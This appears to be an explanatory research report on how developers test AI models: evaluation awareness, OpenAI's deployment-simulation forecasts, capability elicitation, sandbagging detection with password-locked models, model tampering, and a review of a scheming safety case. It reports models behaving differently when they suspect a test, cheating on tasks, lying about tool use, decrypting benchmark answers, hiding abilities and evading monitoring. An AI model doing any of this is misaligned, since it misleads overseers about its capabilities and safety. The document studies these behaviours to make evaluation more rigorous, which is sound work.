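UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The figures come from Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, which gave one of these models, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

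These percentages aren't comparable, because each depends on the scenarios and on what counts as awareness. AISI's 96% includes runs in which the model only raised the possibility that it was being tested. Counting voiced suspicions can also underestimate awareness, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

Anthropic therefore also looks at models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The evidence scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

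cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic doesn't report how these choices changed. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or comply because it thinks nobody can get hurt. The 43% could include both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among its limitations.

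### Whether recognition changes behavior

OpenAI states that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. The most direct way to measure this influence is to add or remove a sign of testing and compare the results.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other environments built as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. Its low scores on the traps may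 therefore partly reflect an ability to recognize them.

Researchers can also suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognizing tests had prevented some misbehavior, although weakening those patterns could also have affected the model in other ways.

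Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of the test's purpose. For example, an agent might continue despite a warning because it thinks the test rewards persistence.

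An experiment by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research also suggests that a model's beliefs about what earns a high score affect its behavior. The researchers trained two copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents, so that one would believe the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and the other would believe it rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9% of the time, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026).

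A tester can't assume that a model's awareness of being tested always biases results in the same direction. Souly and colleagues thought awareness of the simulation might have raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

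Recognizing a test can distort a model's capability scores as well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test it recognized.

### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's deployment simulation reduces the signs of testing by starting from conversations that people had for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

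1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and record how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
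5. After release, apply the same procedures to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

In terms of conditional rates, the forecast for one kind of misbehavior is

Σ D_old(x) · r_new(x),

where D_old(x) is how common conversation x was with the old model, and r_new(x) is how often the new model misbehaves in it. The rate after release replaces D_old with D_new, so the method relies on the stable mixture assumption. It also assumes that the new model behaves the same way in the replay as it would in the product.

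Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations involved four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, using GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven categories were kinds of prohibited or harmful content, and the other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background.

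The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its final forecasts after the model's release, but the day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The team had registered an earlier set before release and replaced it after making the simulation more realistic.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine content categories across three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

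Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they predicted no change. Without these three cases, the simulation would be right in nine out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. Developers also can't know beforehand which rates will change substantially, and across all 27 cases the simulation's advantage was much smaller. It was right in 20, and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

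Forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. But a developer could also simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. To compare the two approaches for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p against the K cases of misbehavior found in N real replies:

loss = −[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N.

The loss is lower when the forecast gives the real count a higher probability. Deployment simulation had a lower loss than assuming unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that it forecasts better overall. The forecasts registered before release gave almost the same result (p = 0.64).

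The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lies about tools would roughly triple, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly offset this success in the average loss. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

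In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later detected it by running their automated audit on a simulation of that model's release. Deployment simulation can therefore reveal misbehavior that is absent from the original conversations, because the new model writes its own replies. But this is a single, fairly common behavior, so detecting it is only limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

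The behavior was hard to forecast even though it was already known. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by only about a factor of three.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let A be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, and C the real rate. Then

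A/C = (A/B) · (B/C).

A/B measures the effect of using older conversations, because the model and simulation are the same in both. B/C measures the effect of the simulation, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same in both. The errors can cancel out. For example, the forecast will be exactly right if older conversations double the estimate and the simulation halves it.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, far below the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. This is encouraging, because developers can fix software more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. The researchers would need to make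 new forecasts to confirm that the fix worked.

Developers can look for such errors before a release by replaying the current model's past conversations, having the same model respond again, and comparing how often behaviors appear with their rates in real use. This check could still miss a flaw in the replay that affects only something the new model does.

Changes in how people use a model also matter. The rate of misbehavior often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations may improve forecasts. But OpenAI changed the models' instructions and other settings during these periods, so users may not have caused all the variation.

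### Whether models recognize the replay

The researchers compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, simulated ones and traditional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about oversight.

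| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judged it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model said it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasoned about oversight | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The separate copy seemed to recognize traditional tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

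The first two rows also show that a model can often recognize a test without saying so. GPT-5.2 could identify almost every alignment test when asked, but it mentioned being tested in at most about a quarter of them. The low rate of voiced suspicion in the simulation would therefore be weak evidence by itself. The first row is more convincing, because a model can't react to a difference it can't detect.

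However, this experiment replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, the new model is given an older model's earlier replies, and it might recognize that they don't sound like its own. A more capable model might also detect signs that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. An agent that edits files or sends network requests depends on the state of systems that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm that testers want to forecast.

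Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the additional resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

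This is good evidence that testers can simulate coding tools well, although a stronger judge might still see differences. The sample included only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The original session is also less useful when the new agent acts very differently, as it might when misbehaving in a new way.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

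*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its real one, even on conversations more than a year older than the model. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The largest increase was for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

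Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the difference, since the average error for all misaligned behavior was far smaller. WildChat contains little that resembles an agent's work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

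Public records of agents at work could help fill this gap. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in a similar share. These are observed rates rather than forecasts, but researchers could try replaying such sessions with newer models.

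Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models with published scores from the automated auditing tool Petri, the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehavior in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Both rankings might reflect a general tendency to behave safely. Or common failures, such as inventing facts, might dominate both scores, in which case the agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

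### Conditions that replay can't supply

Replay is least informative about rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for an audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations to detect it reliably. They assumed that the audit finds any kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance for each. A behavior must then appear about 20 times on average, because random variation will sometimes bring the count below ten. The threshold is therefore

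20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.00286%.

The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, which is evidence that none occurred in more than about 0.0028% of conversations. A behavior just below that threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion conversations, and the threshold would be higher if the audit were less sensitive than assumed. The threshold also applies only to the audit after release. By the same standard, an audit of 200,000 simulated conversations before release could reliably detect only behaviors that occur in more than 0.01% of conversations.

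Graders judge several categories by what the model writes in its reasoning. For example, they count a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knows it is false. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If a future model stopped writing down that it knows a claim is false, its measured rate of fabrication could fall without any change in its honesty. Comparing forecasts with real use wouldn't reveal this, because both rely on the same graders.

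Replaying a single reply also leaves out how the user would have responded to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. People may also bring different tasks to a more capable model, which simulating more turns of old conversations wouldn't capture.

The main sample excluded Codex, traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, enterprise customers, and conversations with attachments. Agents do much of their long, unsupervised work in these settings. The attacks in the 2026 cybersecurity tests came after many steps of failed work with an open internet connection, a situation that single replies to ChatGPT users would rarely recreate.

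Some conditions are missing from all past conversations, such as a model using a tool that no earlier model had. Importance sampling could help find rare failures in old conversations, but Williams and colleagues point out that it wouldn't be enough if those conversations don't bring out the risks of a new ability. Testers have to create the missing conditions themselves, which again gives the model a chance to recognize the test.

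## Capability elicitation and claims that a model cannot do something

Testers who want to know what a model can do need the conditions under which it does best, however artificial those are. Let s(e) be a model's score on a task under elicitation e, meaning one choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and changes to the model. The model's ability is the best score that any permitted choice would bring out:

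C = max s(e), over all permitted choices of e.

Testers try only some of these choices, so their best score is a lower bound on C. The difference between that score and C is the *elicitation gap*. The score can exceed C if something inflates it, as when Claude Opus 4.6 found and decrypted the answers to a benchmark.

The word "permitted" matters because a prompt can supply the ability it is supposed to reveal. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives the example of translating single French words. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

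### How large the gap is

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much scores rise when models get more computation. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model got a much larger token budget than usual, summarized its earlier work when the record grew too long, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right.

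| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (hard clinical questions) | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

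The two columns come from the same runs, so the gains can't be added together. The FrontierMath figures are rough because the sample had only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. A larger budget could raise scores less on the software benchmarks because testers already give models millions of tokens on them.

Repeated submission can also make a model look more useful than it is. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model couldn't identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. An attacker often gets such feedback by seeing whether a break-in works, but a patient asking a medical question does not.

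Even these expanded budgets didn't always reach the models' limits. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving near the cap of 50 million tokens. Newer models also usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so tests with a small fixed budget may miss more of each new generation's ability.

An agent's score also depends on its tools and its *scaffold*, the software that manages its steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) argues that published scores reflect both what a model can do and what its scaffold allows. It adds that METR, which evaluates AI models, treats its own published results as reasonable lower bounds.

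Academic papers add another gap by testing older models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine and law. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the lag is uncertain, because the median gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with an index score.

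An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Small losses can compound. If nine choices of model and settings each preserve 95% of the achievable performance, and the losses are independent, 63% of that performance remains (0.95⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real losses interact and can partly offset one another.

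### The argument that a model lacks an ability

A developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out some dangerous task needs an upper bound, and a low score doesn't provide one. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the model had the ability, strong elicitation would bring it out.
2. The testers applied strong elicitation.
3. The ability did not appear.
4. The model therefore lacks the ability, up to a margin.

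Testers can support the third premise with enough independent trials on tasks that cover the whole ability. The second premise depends on whose efforts they are trying to match. An attacker may spend more than the testers did, or use a better scaffold built six months later. The margin has to allow for both possibilities.

The first premise is the hardest to check, because nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability. Researchers therefore build models with a known hidden ability and measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers. If b is the score before elicitation and s the score after it, the share recovered is

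f = (s − b)/(C − b), which gives C = b + (s − b)/f.

Suppose elicitation raises a model's score from 12% to 20%. The estimate of its true ability then depends on how well the method works.

| Share of the hidden ability that the method recovers | Estimated true ability |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20.4% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 44% | 30% |
| 10% | 92% |

This calculation assumes that the method recovers the same share of hidden capability from the real model as from the artificial ones. It also fails if the method recovers nothing. The score then stays at 12%, as it would for a model with no hidden capability, so the test gives no upper bound.

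### Models built to hide an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained *password-locked models* to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually worked. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the ability in other subjects too, even when the subjects had different passwords.

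The results were worse when good demonstrations weren't available. Training on a weaker model's answers didn't restore full performance, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Rewarding the locked model for correct answers through reinforcement learning recovered most of its coding ability, but often failed on mathematics because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. These weaker results are a concern for very capable models, which may be able to do tasks that people can't demonstrate.

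*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, compared several elicitation methods on locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that study, prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and that adjusting the model's internal activity failed.

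A model is *sandbagging* when it conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this without knowing where to look. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those two. Black-box detection, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, failed.

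The auditors did better once they could train the models, though they still classified only two of the five correctly. For each task, they fine-tuned a model on one correct demonstration from a stronger model. This fully restored the performance of a sandbagging model that had underperformed on many tasks. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time to train it on those. When the researchers trained it on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

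When the researchers trained the broadly sandbagging model on one task, it usually improved on others too. The model that hid only its hacking ability showed almost no such improvement. So a tester who can't write a demonstration of the dangerous task can't assume that training on a safer one will be enough.

The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the auditors continued to suspect it wrongly. An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less for an inability claim, which depends on how well the model can perform, regardless of why it scored lower before. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing underperformance through training may work better for developers than trying to identify which models are sandbagging.

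### Changing internal activity

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, but testers can also leave them alone and edit the activity they produce. Le and colleagues compare a model's activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it sandbags, and find a direction v that separates the two. They then replace the activity h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v + t·v.

The first subtraction removes the activity's value along v, and the last term sets it to t, the value in the honest state. This edit is applied at a few layers of the model.

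Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning recovers. It also worked on models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning.

The experiments suggest why earlier attempts to adjust internal activity failed. In one small model, the value along v was about −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31 and then jumped. A small increase would leave the value below that threshold. Setting it to zero would too, and doing so recovered only 26% of the lost performance.

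The method was less reliable on three models from *The Elicitation Game*, where it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. Under the earlier formula, a developer who assumed 95% recovery when the true share was 44% would estimate an ability of 20% instead of 30%. The edit also failed on a model trained with circuit-breaking, a defense that repeatedly diverts the activity associated with a forbidden ability.

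A tester would also need examples of the model's honest activity, which Le and colleagues could get from locked models by supplying the password. The direction they found carried over between subjects but not between methods of causing sandbagging, because prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced a different direction. So a tester who didn't know why a model was underperforming might edit the wrong direction.

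Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, switched off parts of the model. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on information from earlier tokens. The researchers measured which heads' activity varied together when four models answered general-knowledge questions, first honestly and then under instructions to answer wrongly. Heads within the same group were less closely linked when the models were told to answer wrongly, in every model and with every grouping method.

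Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered part of the suppressed performance. It recovered more than switching off random sets of heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. These results make it unlikely that the gain came simply from disrupting the model. But the researchers chose the heads by comparing honest and sandbagging runs, so a tester would again need runs in which the model was known to be honest.

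### Altering a model to get a more cautious estimate

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testers should stress a model more severely than its users will, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above what they expect. If a model doesn't show an ability even after testers alter its parameters or internal activations, an ordinary user is less likely to bring it out with a prompt.

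The researchers used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, "unlearn" hazardous biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the original model and three of the unlearning methods. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack |
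|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After representation rerouting, a tester who tried only prompts would have concluded that the targeted knowledge was almost gone. Sixteen or fewer steps of fine-tuning undid every unlearning method that left the model generally useful. Tamper Attack Resistance was harder to undo, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently.

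Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of the model, saved at different stages of unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also matched or beat a private prompt-based attack from AISI that most of the team couldn't see.

In the other five cases, the fine-tuning result was not an upper bound. Prompts also worked better than tampering on the original model. Tampering therefore tends to give a more cautious estimate but doesn't guarantee an upper bound. All 65 versions came from a single 8-billion-parameter model, so larger models could behave differently. *TamperBench* (2026), a later toolkit that standardizes these attacks and defenses, should make this easier to check.

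When a model's parameters are public, tampering also directly tests what users can do, because they can fine-tune the model themselves. If knowledge returns after sixteen training steps, anyone with modest technical skill can recover it, however the model responds to prompts.

### Whether the results carry over to real models

Hiding that researchers train into a model may be easier to undo than hiding that arises naturally. A password lock can be a simple switch, and researchers usually add it at the end of training, on top of an ability the model has just practiced. Greenblatt and colleagues checked part of this by locking some very small models from the start of training. These models took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. Early locks therefore also seem fairly easy to undo, but the test doesn't show what happens if a model hides an ability for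 more complicated reasons.

There are also few test cases. Training restored the performance of both sandbagging models in the main auditing game, but by the same calculation as for a test with no failures, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78% among similar models. Eleven successes in eleven cases would lower that limit to 24%, and only for models whose capabilities were hidden in similar ways.

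Another objection is that fine-tuning may teach an ability instead of revealing it. This clearly happened when Taylor and colleagues trained models to play tic-tac-toe. The opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win or draw every game by copying the demonstration. The model that hid its hacking ability gained about 35 points from training but only 13 when given its password, so training probably improved it beyond its original level.

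Using very few demonstrations limits how much a model can learn from them. Testers can also train a comparison model that lacks the ability. If it improves just as much, the training probably taught some of the ability. Testers would then overestimate what the original model can do. This is the safer error when the claim is that a model cannot do something, although it might lead a developer to restrict the model unnecessarily.

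A model might also resist the training. Taylor and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model performs well on tasks it recognizes as training but keeps underperforming elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it could avoid producing any good answers, leaving nothing to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues' longest reinforcement-learning runs used about 32,000 attempts. If a model gave a good answer once in a million attempts, a run of that length would have about a 3% chance of producing one. The password-locked models had no strategy for resisting training, so their results can't show whether a capable model could resist it this way.

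Fine-tuning has limits too. Training on another model's demonstrations can disrupt the way a reasoning model works, and open-ended research may have no correct answer to demonstrate. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what a model could do with better tools. A strong test therefore needs to combine fine-tuning with good scaffolds and large computing budgets.

### How narrow tests weakened one inability claim

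In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one covered *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Situational awareness here means that a model knows facts about its own circumstances, seeks out more, and uses them to get things done.

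*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month examination of the safety case. The case relied on eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked essentially the same thing, whether the model could notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers put the number of distinct tests at about three.

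Suppose a model with situational awareness would still fail any one kind of test half the time, perhaps because it used its tools badly. The probability that it would fail all eleven tests is 1 in 2,048 if they are independent, but 1 in 8 if they amount to only three independent tests. In the second case, a developer who treated all eleven as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence that the model lacks situational awareness.

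Most of the tests also took place in a single session on a Linux computer. They couldn't detect awareness that a model builds up over many sessions or gets from information its users supply. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model didn't reliably show the tested behaviors, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked situational awareness.

Elicitation was also weak. According to the reviewers, DeepMind used no techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities and gave no argument to rule out sandbagging, though it acknowledged that sandbagging or poor elicitation could explain the low scores. The tests recorded only whether the model acted on its situation, so the results couldn't show whether a model that did nothing was unaware of its situation or aware of it.

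The review is limited because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for making the argument unusually explicit and publishing its tests, which made their criticism possible.

Even a sound claim that a model cannot do something may not be enough to show that a system is safe. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update sent through a trusted channel disrupted about 8.5 million computers. An AI agent with similar access could cause severe harm by mistake, without having to hide anything.

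### Why elicitation reveals less about dispositions

Elicitation suits capability claims because each new prompt, tool or round of training can raise the best score so far but cannot lower it. When testers study a disposition, the same changes may lead them to measure a different tendency from the one they meant to study.

If testers train a copy of an agent to attack outside systems and it succeeds, they learn that the model can carry out such attacks after a little training, but not whether the original would attack anyone, because the training may have created that tendency. Training on ordinary prompts also wouldn't show what the original does when it meets a rare cue. Evaluation awareness is harder to overcome when testing what a model would do than when testing what it can do, because testers can't train a model to behave as it would in real use without already knowing what that behavior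 is.

A capability bound does limit some dispositions. If c(x) is the highest chance that the model could carry out a harmful act under condition x, and r(x) is how often it actually does so, then

r(x) ≤ c(x).

If a model succeeds at causing a particular harm at most 1% of the time even when it tries, it can't cause that harm in more than 1% of sessions. But if it could succeed 95% of the time, we can conclude only that the rate is somewhere between 0% and 95%.

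In AISI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra, one added sentence made severe attacks much rarer without removing any of the model's skills. Once a model can clearly do something harmful, further elicitation can't show that it is safe. Its developer has to measure how often the model does so, or rely on safeguards that stop it.
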